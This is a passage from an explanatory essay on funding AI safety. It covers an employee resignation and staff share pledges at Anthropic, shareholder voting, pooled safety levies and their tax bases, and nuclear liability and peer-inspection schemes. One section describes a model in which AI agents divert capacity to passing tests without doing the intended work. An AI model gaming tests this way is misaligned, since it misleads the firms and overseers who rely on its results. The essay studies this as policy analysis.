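The letter may still have been useful. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that would both rather stop can race to disaster because each doubts that the other will stop. When senior people at rival companies sign the same letter, each firm has some reason to doubt this less, although signing is much easier than halting a training run.

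### Resigning

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes him as writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He also suggested that a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary.

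Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months when he left. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that employees' shares don't start to vest until they have been there for six months, so he left with none. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* adds that the money barely affected his decision. Giving up the shares made his warning easier to believe, because he could no longer profit from a rise in Anthropic's share price. Other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, and Mills presumes that their shares had already vested. Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, however, so he still has money in the industry. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

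Anthropic can hire someone else to do pretraining. If it filled the post after three months with a person 90 percent as productive, it would lose about a third of a year's work in the first year and a tenth in each year after that. It would lose much more if the person leaving were one of the few nobody can replace. When a safety researcher resigns, the company loses safety work instead, and Coxon had moved to safety research a week before he left.

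Coxon's resignation probably had more effect as publicity. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 percent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes three Anthropic researchers, including Coxon, going public with such warnings. Amodei published his plan for slowing the industry four days after Coxon left, but he gave other reasons, and the timing may be a coincidence.

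Hubinger and Williams had also signed the July letter, and both spoke out while still employed. Staying at a company that you think could help to kill everyone can make sense if you work on safety, as both do. Their resignations would slow their employers very little and would remove people who try to make the models less dangerous.

An employee can also move to a more careful employer, perhaps for less money. A researcher who leaves a job paying 1 million dollars a year for a nonprofit job paying 300,000 (both figures are invented) gives up 700,000 dollars a year that she could have donated. The move does more good than the donation only if her work at the nonprofit is worth more than what the nonprofit could buy with that money. A move between companies can also reward the more careful one. Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, which is one example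 that supports Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract recruits.

### Giving shares away

Anthropic's share sale let staff donate amounts that few employees anywhere have been able to give. The table lists the main commitments.

| Commitment | Size | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' personal pledge | 80% of their equity | $112bn at the offer price of $83 |
| Employees' personal pledges | Varies by employee | About $23bn |
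| Company matching of those pledges | More than 550 million shares | About $53bn |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, nearly 850 million shares | About $80bn at $95 a share |

The value of the founders' pledge comes from Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The other figures come from UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which repeats estimates by TechCrunch and share numbers from the company's filing.

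These sums move with the share price. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that each founder was worth an estimated 3.7 billion dollars, which would have made the same 80 percent worth about 21 billion. By November it was worth more than five times as much, although the founders had not promised a larger share. They can also change their minds, as Canelakes (2026) points out in her title, *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

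Employees have more reason to keep their pledges because Anthropic matches their donations. It adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff donate, and one for every share from newer staff. If a longer-serving employee backs out of a $1 million pledge, her chosen charity could therefore lose $4 million. The estimates in the table imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1, so most of the pledged value probably comes from longer-serving staff.

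Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Those who pledged before then were promising to give later, and people with present bias tend to be more generous when the giving is in the future. If many of them then gave less than they had pledged, even though the share price had held up, present bias would be a plausible reason. If most gave in full, the donation match might be the reason.

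Other shareholders pay for the match, because issuing shares for it makes every other share worth slightly less. The 550 million shares set aside for matching are about 3 percent of the company, since 850 million shares are 5 percent. An employee's donation is private spending, but the match spreads most of the cost over all the company's owners, much as a levy would spread it over all developers.

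It is unknown how much of this will pay for AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund is meant to increase AI's benefits for humanity, and its first commitment was 200 million dollars to study AI's effect on workers. Staff choose their own causes, and TechCrunch's interviews suggest they will favour AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. Pollard reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share.

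Even a tenth of the 76 billion dollars from employees and matching would be a large sum for the field of safety research. It would come to 7.6 billion dollars, at least seven times what Anthropic's own safety compute could have cost in a year at the rate of early 2026. But the donors could spread the money over decades, and no donation to an outside charity can make Anthropic delay a model.

### Why a vote costs less than a gift

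In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compare two ways of changing a company that harms outsiders. Exit means selling its shares or boycotting its products, while voice means staying and using a vote. They find that voice leads the company to do what is best for society if most investors care even slightly about other people, while exit achieves this only if everybody cares a good deal.

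Selling shares or resigning in protest puts little pressure on a company because someone else usually takes the place of the person who leaves. An investor who sells shares in a careless company must sell them to someone who probably minds the carelessness less. The share price may fall a little, but the company changes course only if so many people sell that the lower price costs its owners more than the change would. The seller also gives up the chance to vote for change in the company's next decision. Resignations work in much the same way when the company can hire replacements.

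A vote is powerful because it makes all the owners share the cost. Suppose an employee owns 0.01 percent of a company that could spend 1 billion dollars on safety, which would bring people outside the company 3 billion dollars in benefits. If the owners vote for the spending, she loses 100,000 dollars, whereas if she donated the 1 billion herself, she would bear the whole cost.

How much she must care about others to vote for the spending depends on her share of the company. Let w be the value she puts on a dollar for someone else, compared with a dollar for herself. If she owns a share s of the company, the spending costs C, and outsiders gain B, she will vote for it when

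w × (B − (1 − s) × C) > s × C

The left side is everyone else's gain minus the other owners' losses, all multiplied by w, which measures how much she cares about other people. The right side is her own loss. If B is 3 billion and C is 1 billion, w needs to be only 0.005 percent. A personal donation that does the same good per dollar brings others 3 dollars of benefit for each dollar she gives, so she will donate only if w is above a third.

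| Decision | Own cost | How much the person must value a dollar for others |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, owning 0.01% | $100,000 | 0.005 cents |
| Vote, owning 1.4% (about one Anthropic founder's stake) | $14 million | 0.7 cents |
| Vote, owning 10% | $100 million | 5 cents |
| Decide alone, owning the whole company | $1 billion | 33 cents |
| Donate $100,000 | $100,000 | 33 cents |
| Donate $100,000 with a 3-to-1 match | $100,000 | 11 cents |

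Someone who holds a 0.01 percent stake and values a stranger's dollar at 1 cent would vote for the spending but would not donate, even with the match. This repeats the five-firm example within a single company, with shareholders in place of firms.

The small chance that one vote decides the result doesn't change this calculation, because it reduces her expected loss and the expected benefit to others by the same proportion. If the chance is one in a thousand, her expected loss falls from 100,000 dollars to 100. Similarly, an employee who signed the letter in July risked a small share of the cost of a slowdown in return for a small chance of a much larger benefit to everyone.

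### Large stakes, weak votes and retaliation

The model fits AI employees less well when their stakes are large. At Anthropic's offer price, 0.01 percent of the company was worth about 140 million dollars, so 100,000 dollars would matter little to someone who owned that much. A six-month delay that took a tenth off the company's value would cost her 14 million. The formula treats the two amounts alike if the benefits grow in proportion, but a person may feel the larger one much more strongly, especially if nearly all her wealth is in one company. Anthropic reduced this problem slightly in 2025, when it let employees who had been there at least two years sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of 2 million dollars each (The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). It also asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, according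 to Fore, although candidates who want the job can easily guess which answer the company wants.

Employees may also use their influence against caution. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that the OpenAI staff who pressed for Altman's return in November 2023 held valuable equity. Money need not have been their main motive, since many may have thought the board was wrong. Still, the episode shows that a company can't easily ignore staff who act together, because it could not replace them all. Broccardo and colleagues' result in favour of voice requires most voters to care about outsiders. They find that exit does more if most voters are purely selfish, though neither exit nor voice generally leads to the best outcome.

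Staff at Anthropic have much less influence through formal votes, because their shares cannot outvote those of the seven founders, who each own about 1.4 percent of the company. In the example, a founder who valued a stranger's dollar at just 0.7 cents would support the spending, and people who promise to give away 80 percent of their wealth presumably value it at more than that.

The model leaves out rivals, which may explain why the founders haven't slowed the company down much more than they have. If Anthropic slowed down alone, outsiders might gain only $0.8 billion for each $1 billion it spent. Even a founder who cared as much about strangers as about himself would then vote against slowing down, though he would vote for a rule that made every developer slow down if the benefits exceeded the total cost. The founders might also overestimate the good that comes from staying ahead, and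 nobody outside the company can check that belief against their votes.

The risk of retaliation changes the calculation for ordinary staff more than any of these factors. An employee bears the cost of a policy only if it passes, but a manager can punish her for signing a letter even if her signature has no effect. For example, if signing openly carries a 1 percent chance of losing unvested shares worth 2 million dollars, the expected cost is 20,000 dollars. If her signature has a one in 10,000 chance of bringing about the billion-dollar policy, the expected gain to others is about 200,000 dollars. She will sign only if she values a stranger's dollar at 10 cents or more, about 2,000 times the minimum in a secret vote.

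Employees had reason to fear speaking out when OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the vested equity of staff who criticised it. The risk was much smaller in July 2026, when one company's chief executive signed the letter and another said his company had helped with the wording. It would be larger for a letter that asked one company to slow down while its rivals did not. A secret ballot would protect staff who wanted to ask for that. The 267 people who signed anonymously in July had some of the same protection, but anonymous signatures are less likely to persuade rivals or senators.

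## A pooled levy: how large, on what, and whether it adds to spending

None of the measures that developers proposed in 2026 included a pooled levy, a compulsory charge that pays for safety work through a common fund. A levy may raise total safety spending by less than it collects, because developers that already pay for safety voluntarily can cut that spending. In the simplest case, they cut it by exactly as much as the levy takes.

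### When a levy only replaces voluntary spending

The economist Peter Warr showed in 1983 that moving money between people who all contribute to a public good leaves their total contribution unchanged. In 1986 Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian set out when this result holds and when it fails, including when a tax pays for the public good. If people contribute less voluntarily because of such a tax, economists call the fall crowding out.

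Suppose two labs have 100 each, and each wants to maximise its own remaining funds multiplied by the two labs' total safety spending. One more unit of safety spending raises this product by roughly the lab's remaining funds and lowers it by roughly the existing safety total, so a lab stops spending when the two are equal. If both labs decide alone, each spends 33.3 on safety and keeps 66.7, for total safety spending of 66.7.

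A government then takes 20 from each lab and spends the 40 on safety. Each lab still wants its remaining funds to equal total safety spending, so each cuts its voluntary giving to 13.3, and the total stays at 66.7.

| Levy on each lab | Voluntary giving by each | Total safety spending | Each lab's remaining funds | Funds × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 4,444 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 4,444 |
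| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 70 | 0 | 140 | 30 | 4,200 |

A levy of up to 33.3 per lab doesn't raise total safety spending, because each lab would have given that much anyway and cuts its voluntary giving by the same amount. A developer could therefore endorse a small levy as a gesture, knowing that it can recover the money from its own safety budget. A levy above 33.3 does raise the total, because the labs have no voluntary giving left to cut. Both labs are best off with a levy of 50, and a levy above 66.7 would leave them worse off than no levy.

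The result also fails when the levy reaches a firm that gives nothing. Suppose one lab has 160 and the other has 40. The richer lab gives 80, and the poorer one gives nothing because the total is already larger than its own funds. A levy of 20 on the richer lab changes nothing. A levy of 20 on the poorer lab raises the total to 90, because the richer lab cuts its giving by only 10. The poorer lab would be worse off and would vote against the levy. Among real developers, the non-contributors might be small companies, or large ones whose leaders care little about safety. A levy would add most to total spending when charged to those companies, and least when charged to companies that already spend heavily.

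Crowding out is also weaker when the fund pays for something the labs would not have bought. In the example of two equal labs, each might value a unit spent by the fund only half as much as a unit it spends itself, perhaps because much of the fund's work protects outsiders. A levy of 20 per lab would then reduce each lab's voluntary giving to 20 instead of 13.3, and total spending would rise from 66.7 to 80. However, both labs would be worse off than without the levy. They would support a fund that does the research they want, but that is also the fund they could most easily offset by cutting their own spending.

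Some safety spending also brings a developer benefits that a common fund can't replace. Anthropic would still need to guard its own model weights if a fund paid for security research, and a reputation for care might still help it recruit. The economist James Andreoni argued in 1990 that people also get a "warm glow" from their own giving, and so do not treat a tax as a full substitute. Developers are most likely to cut research they would publish anyway, since the fund's version would serve them nearly as well.

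The fund could also raise spending on safety without increasing the amount of research. If experienced safety researchers are scarce, the fund might hire them away from developers, and the same people would then be doing the research at higher salaries.

### How much would be worth spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, about 10 million dollars. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than the US economy produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that comes to about 5,000 dollars per person a year. Jones concludes that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the money reduces the risk.

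He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He writes that many experts think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

How well the money works matters as much as the size of the risk. Spending that could halve a 1 percent risk would be worth up to 50,000 dollars to each person, but only up to 20,000 if it could remove just a fifth of the risk. According to *preventing the terminator scenario*, a post on the investment blog klementoninvesting, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 8.3 percent of GDP a year if the risk is half its main level, 5.9 percent if safety work can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 percent if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

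Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even for people who put no value on future generations. But these people would not spend the money on their own, because one person's 1,000 dollars a year would hardly change her own risk. If every American paid that much, a fund would have about 340 billion dollars a year to reduce the risk to everyone.

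The estimate relies on a 10 million dollar figure that comes mostly from small risks and modest payments, so the figure may not apply to a risk that would cost more than a year's income to remove. The effect of safety research is also much harder to predict than that of a seat belt. Jones's lower figure of 1 percent is therefore more useful than his largest results, though it too assumes that researchers could use the money well.

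One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, about nine times Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A levy on a few developers could not raise that much, so spending on this scale would need a broader tax. According to Gan, Jones asks on his last page whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should fund safety research. Everyone who buys the chips would share the cost, including companies that never train a frontier model.

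Other proposals would take a share of what the industry spends. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic put about 6 percent of its research compute into safety in July, so a third would be more than five times as much. Just Capital (2025) reports a survey in which most of the American public and most investors wanted companies to put more than 5 percent of their total AI spending into safety. The survey's summary doesn't mention a levy or what people would give up to pay for it. It also claims that 5 percent comes to "hundreds of billions" of dollars, which would require companies to be spending at least $4 trillion on AI.

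A fixed share is easier to explain than Jones's calculation, but it ties the safety budget to the industry's spending instead of to the danger. The safety budget would double if developers doubled their spending on harmless products, but would stay the same if a cheap new method made models more dangerous.

### A bigger safety budget and a faster race

Even when a levy adds to safety spending, developers can trade some of the extra safety for speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion to Gan's paper on compute, models three developers that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. It covers the period from the automation of machine-learning engineering until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The table shows the effect of a rule that raises the share of compute every developer puts into safety.

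| Compute for safety | Compute for capability research when developers race | Chance of catastrophe when developers race | Chance of catastrophe under a common limit on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Giving safety research five times as much compute reduces the chance of catastrophe by less than a third. This is partly because of diminishing returns, as five times the compute produces only about 1.6 times as much safety knowledge per month. Developers also speed up, because slowing down removes less danger when safety research is better. In a related test that makes safety research more productive instead of giving it more compute, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

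The common limit in the last column lowers the chance of catastrophe far more because developers no longer compete on speed. But it nearly halts capability research. With 5 percent of compute in safety, the developers put only 0.06 percent into capability research, and the period lasts 69 months instead of 18. A milder limit, which delays the end of the period by at most 12 months, brings the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent with safety still at 5 percent of compute. In this model, a common delay of up to a year therefore reduces the chance of catastrophe more than a fivefold rise in safety compute does.

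The model probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up, because it counts no income from customers during the race. In the bottom row, developers therefore use all their compute for capability research and safety, leaving none for customers. A real company that did this would soon struggle to pay for its chips. Still, a levy that pays for safety research doesn't by itself make a developer less eager to be first, so it can't replace a limit on speed.

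### Customers or capability research

In Gan's model of compute, a developer that pays a levy has to cut either service to customers or capability research. His scenario covers the same 18-month period as the companion paper and starts with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to serving customers.

Each percentage point moved from capability research to safety delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. This gives safety researchers more time, so a point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more risk than a point taken from customers.

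The delay also harms customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need when the period ends. How much they lose depends on how much of that compute they could use. Gan again caps customers' loss at 11.5 percent of their services and compares how much risk each source removes for the same loss.

If customers could use all the freed compute at once, their share would jump from 45 to 95 percent at the end of the period. Delay would then mean losing a lot of service, and taking compute from research would remove about a quarter less risk per unit of lost service than taking it from customers. If the freed machines were unsuitable for serving customers, delay would mean losing much less service, and taking compute from research would remove about a third more risk per unit than taking it from customers. The two options are equal when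 customers' share after the period is 63.5 percent. If the share is lower, capability research should contribute some of the compute.

This funding threshold depends on the size of the sacrifice, because each further cut leaves customers with less compute and so hurts them more. Once the regulator allows customers to lose more than about 30 percent of their services, drawing on capability research does less harm than cutting those services further, even if customers could use every freed chip.

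The threshold also depends on how much of its compute a developer already uses for research. If that share is above 64 percent, more of the research compute should go to safety regardless of how much compute customers can use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. He concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so Anthropic's research share could be below 64 percent.

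Gan took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and the 18-month period from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the starting shares of compute and several other numbers. The funding threshold doesn't depend on the 75 percent, and is the same when he starts from 25 percent. It does depend on how quickly extra services lose their value to customers. If they lose value faster than in his main case, the threshold rises above 100 percent, so some of the funding should always come from research. If they lose value more slowly, it falls to 43 percent, and customers should pay even if they can't use the freed compute. Gan describes the rate he assumes as a choice about how to value services, not as an estimate.

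The timing of safety spending also matters. A constant safety share paid for by customers lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 58 percent, against 51 percent for the plan that does much of the safety work early. That plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety and then tapers off. A levy on a fast-growing company's revenue would instead collect little at first and most of the money later. The fund could spend earlier by borrowing against future payments, if lenders believed that legislators would keep the levy.

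### Revenue, computing power or risk

American politicians have already proposed several taxes on AI, mostly for purposes other than safety. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time tax, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology companies finance a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental costs. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' use of electricity.

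Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for oversight. A safety levy would mainly serve the last purpose. They point out that governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, while many methods for overseeing AI are still new. Congress can also pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other laws need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. Reconciliation covers only measures that mainly concern the budget, so it might not cover rules on how a safety fund chooses its projects.

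A levy needs a base, the quantity on which the government calculates the charge.

| Base | How outsiders could measure it | What it discourages | Who might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Audited accounts | Selling AI services | Developers that train models but sell little |
| All computing power | Chip purchases or cloud records | Every use, including safety research | Developers that move their computing abroad |
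| Computing power for capability research | Classifying each job | Capability research | Developers that call the work something else |
| Risk | Assessors' judgment | Development that assessors consider dangerous | Developers that persuade the assessors |

A levy on revenue is the easiest to collect. At 1 percent, it would have raised about 170 million dollars from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. But it makes serving customers less profitable without making capability research more expensive. A developer could respond by moving compute from customers to research, and it would pay nothing on its best model if it kept that model for internal use.

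A charge on all computing power would reach that developer, but it would also tax safety research and ordinary business uses, and companies could avoid it by training models abroad. Faivre and Cen note a similar problem with electricity taxes, because meters measure electricity use well but cannot separate AI from everything else. Exempting safety research would require someone to decide which computing jobs qualify.

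Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives one reason to tax computing capacity and spend the money on checking how firms use it. In his model, firms give capacity to AI agents that pursue both the firm's profit and apparent achievement, such as passing a test without doing the intended work. The agents divert some capacity to this second aim, and the more they divert, the higher the chance of a loss that harms every firm.

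Firms can pay for verification, which makes diversion less attractive to their agents. But more verification alone does not necessarily leave people better off. When the agents do more useful work, firms want to hire more people and wages rise. Higher wages reduce the profit from further useful work, so the agents again have more reason to divert capacity. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification can leave people better off, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful production. A levy on computing power that paid for verification would be one way to coordinate this shift.

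A levy at a single rate could do harm in some industries. In Pinter's example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity in one of them makes people better off, but the same charge in the other makes them worse off. His model is theoretical, and he got plausible values for it by asking AI models. Their central answers implied fairly little diversion, so the gain from a levy might be small for now.

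A charge on risk would fit the purpose best if anyone could measure risk reliably. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a similar proposal from the AI Futures Project, a cap on the existential risk that each frontier company may create in a month. Outside assessors would judge the risk, and the project gives 1 percent as an example of a cap. A company that stayed at that level for a year would create about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A levy could use the same assessments and charge, say, 100 million dollars for each tenth of a percentage point of monthly risk. If one assessor put a company's monthly risk at 0.2 percent and another at 2 percent, its bill would be either 200 million or 2 billion dollars, so developers would have a strong reason to look for the more lenient assessor.

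### Why a charge cannot decide what is safe to release

Besides raising money, a tax on harm could in principle make a developer take account of the damage it may do to others, and hold back a model when the expected damage is too great. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but can fail if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

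Suppose a model would bring its developer a profit of 50 but might do 1,000 of damage to other people. The regulator puts the chance of that damage at 10 percent, so it expects damage of 100. The developer puts the chance at 2 percent. If the developer must pay for damage after it happens, it expects to pay only 20 and releases the model. A charge of 100 before release, based on the regulator's estimate, would stop the release.

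Charging in advance creates a different problem when the developer can first test the model on a limited group of users. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well, so it overvalues testing and exposes too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more than worried ones. But the regulator can't see what developers believe, and a developer that knew about the surcharge would pretend to be more worried than it was.

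Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct rules avoid the problem because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The regulator sets the size of the test, looks at the results, and then approves or blocks general release. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), adds that charges imposed after damage occurs are also inadequate when the law limits a company's liability.

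The model has only one developer, so it leaves out the race between developers. It also assumes the developer can withdraw a harmful product after the test, so it does not cover a system so dangerous that the test itself could cause a catastrophe. The problem with private beliefs would be at least as serious in either case. A safety fund avoids most of that problem because its levy only has to raise a certain sum. The levy can use a simple base such as revenue, and a regulator can make the decisions about release.

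### Credit for in-house work

Developers would probably ask to subtract their own safety spending from the levy. They have some reason to, since they have the newest models, the staff who understand them and the computers to test them. Such a credit would also favour companies that already spend heavily on safety. In the two-lab example, each lab could meet a levy of 50 by spending 50 on its own safety research, and the total would be 100, the same as if both had paid the fund.

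This only works if the in-house research is genuine. Each lab would like to spend 33.3 on safety. If it can also relabel 16.7 of capability research as safety work, it reaches 50 and owes nothing. Total genuine safety spending then stays at 66.7, the same as without the levy. With a credit of 50 cents for each dollar, a lab would have to relabel 33.3 to avoid the same amount of levy, which would be harder to hide.

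Current records are too crude for an auditor to catch this. Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its registration statement, as quoted by Gan. Its 6 percent estimate for safety relied on staff labelling a week's work as best they could. An auditor would need records of each large job and some way to check what it was for. A credit could also depend heavily on how safety is defined. For example, Altman's later version of OpenAI's compute pledge covered safety across the whole company.

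Some work improves both safety and capability, so even honest records would not settle every case. Gan tests how much a regulator loses by fixing a rule before it knows how safety research works. The loss is small when safety work doesn't also advance capability. In his main case, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known how productive safety research would be. But the loss can reach 5.9 percentage points when safety work does advance capability. The regulator will then have overestimated how much customers sacrifice under the rule, and could have demanded more safety for the same sacrifice.

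A simple safeguard would be to give credit only for results that the developer publishes or shares with other developers. This would exclude much of the product work that companies might relabel as safety work, and would give the public something in return for the credit. It would also exclude some valuable security work, because publishing the details of a security system can help attackers. A levy could cover such work with a small fixed allowance, regardless of what the company claims to have spent.

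### Who spends the money

The closest existing equivalent to a pooled fund is voluntary and very small. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund with more than 10 million dollars from the four companies and several philanthropists. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone takes in 10 million dollars in about an hour and twenty minutes. The fund pays independent researchers, and its early priority was better ways to test models for dangerous capabilities.

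The fund shows that rival developers can jointly pay for work done by outsiders. Free-riding could explain why it is small, but the companies may also have kept it small because they preferred to run their own safety research. There appears to be no public evidence on whether their contributions added to their safety budgets or came out of them.

Who controls the money would matter much more with a compulsory levy. Developers know which problems are urgent, but a committee of developers would probably choose research its members would have funded anyway, which makes crowding out more likely. It might also avoid work that could embarrass them, such as tests that reveal a member's broken promises. A government agency would be more independent, but Faivre and Cen warn that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts and that any AI tax risks political capture.

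An independent board could take advice from developers without giving them a vote. It could first fund what companies have least reason to pay for, such as evaluators who inspect every company, research whose results everyone can use, and protection for people who never buy an AI product. Anthropic's June proposal to have an outside body assign evaluators would fit this arrangement well, because companies would then neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly.

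Money alone would not give outside researchers access to the models they need to study, so the levy could require developers to contribute some compute and model access as well as cash. This would also make the fund's spending less likely to push up the price of scarce chips. But a developer that supplied the computers could see what the researchers were testing, so an evaluator preparing a surprise inspection would need computers from another source.

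The board would also need a way to tell whether the levy was adding to safety work. It could require each developer to report its safety spending, under one definition, for at least a year before the first payment and every year after. If a company's own spending fell soon after the levy began, that would suggest crowding out, especially if similar companies outside the levy did not cut theirs. Developers would have a reason to under-report in the first year, to hide later cuts, so auditors would need to check those figures most carefully. A later start date could make developers more willing to accept the levy, because present bias leads people to give future costs less weight. A fund that pays for damage after an accident, as nuclear operators' pooled liability does, raises different questions, because its cost to each member depends on whether anyone has an accident.

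## Nuclear power's pooled schemes and proposals to copy them

Federal law requires all American nuclear operators to help pay for an accident when the damage exceeds one operator's insurance. The operators also fund an institute that inspects and rates every plant, with help from other plants' engineers. Several proposals would apply similar schemes to AI developers.

### Sharing the bill for an accident

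Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because the threat of enormous claims was deterring private companies from nuclear power, and because it wanted accident victims to be able to collect compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that operators must accept all liability for damage to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, waive most of their legal defences, in return for a cap on what they owe.

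The money comes in two layers. Each site carries 500 million dollars of private insurance, for an average premium of about 1.5 million dollars in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage from an accident exceeds 500 million dollars, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes a further charge, called a retrospective premium, of up to about 158 million dollars per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer could provide 15 billion dollars. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, owners can owe another 5 percent per reactor.

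The table follows two invented claims through the layers.

| | Damage of $5bn | Damage of $20bn |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance at the site | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Retrospective premiums | $4.5bn | $15.0bn |
| 5 percent surcharge | None | $0.75bn |
| Left for Congress to deal with | None | $3.7bn |
| Charge per reactor | $47m | $166m |

Owners would pay this in yearly instalments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) limits the charge to about 24.7 million dollars per reactor in a calendar year. In the smaller accident, each reactor's owner would pay that amount in the first year and about 22.7 million in the second. In the larger one, the payments would take seven years, which could delay compensation. Operators must prove every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit. If an operator refuses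 to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can pay on its behalf, claim its property and eventually end its licence.

Nobody has yet had to pay a retrospective premium, because no American accident has exceeded the first layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million. A worse accident could exhaust both layers. The Congressional Research Service reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The cap for a similar American accident, with three reactors releasing radiation at one site, would be $47.8 billion. Critics therefore call the cap a subsidy, while supporters say victims might wait longer for money, or never get it, under ordinary liability law.

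The scheme pays for compensation but not prevention. It also charges every reactor equally after an accident, so the operator at fault owes no more per reactor than one with a perfect record. That operator would still lose its plant, but the retrospective premium gives operators little extra reason to be careful.

### Inspection by peers

Nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* includes INPO's account of its work, which lists 22 members and an annual budget of about 110 million dollars, mostly from dues based on each member's number of sites and reactors. That is about 1.2 million dollars a year for each operating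 reactor, roughly the same as the liability premium for a single-reactor site.

A team visits each plant about every two years and compares it with standards that often go beyond federal rules. The plant then receives a written report and an overall numerical rating. INPO has about 305 permanent employees. Its members also lend it staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, and they expected to send another 650 people on short assignments in 2025. Between visits, INPO staff watch data from every plant for signs of decline. Operators can see how their reactors compare with the rest of the industry, as INPO's Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

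INPO can't fine anyone. If a member ignores its findings, INPO's chief executive can go to the member's chief executive and then to its board, and INPO can finally suspend the company's membership. Going to the board matters where managers control the safety budget, because the board can overrule them. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no outside body to take its complaint to the board when executives refused its requests for compute.

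INPO also gives its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' collective insurer, which can raise a member's rates if the results are poor. The regulator requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up each site, and this insurer is the only one that provides it. A plant that INPO rated poorly could therefore have trouble keeping the insurance it needs to operate.

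### Why operators agreed

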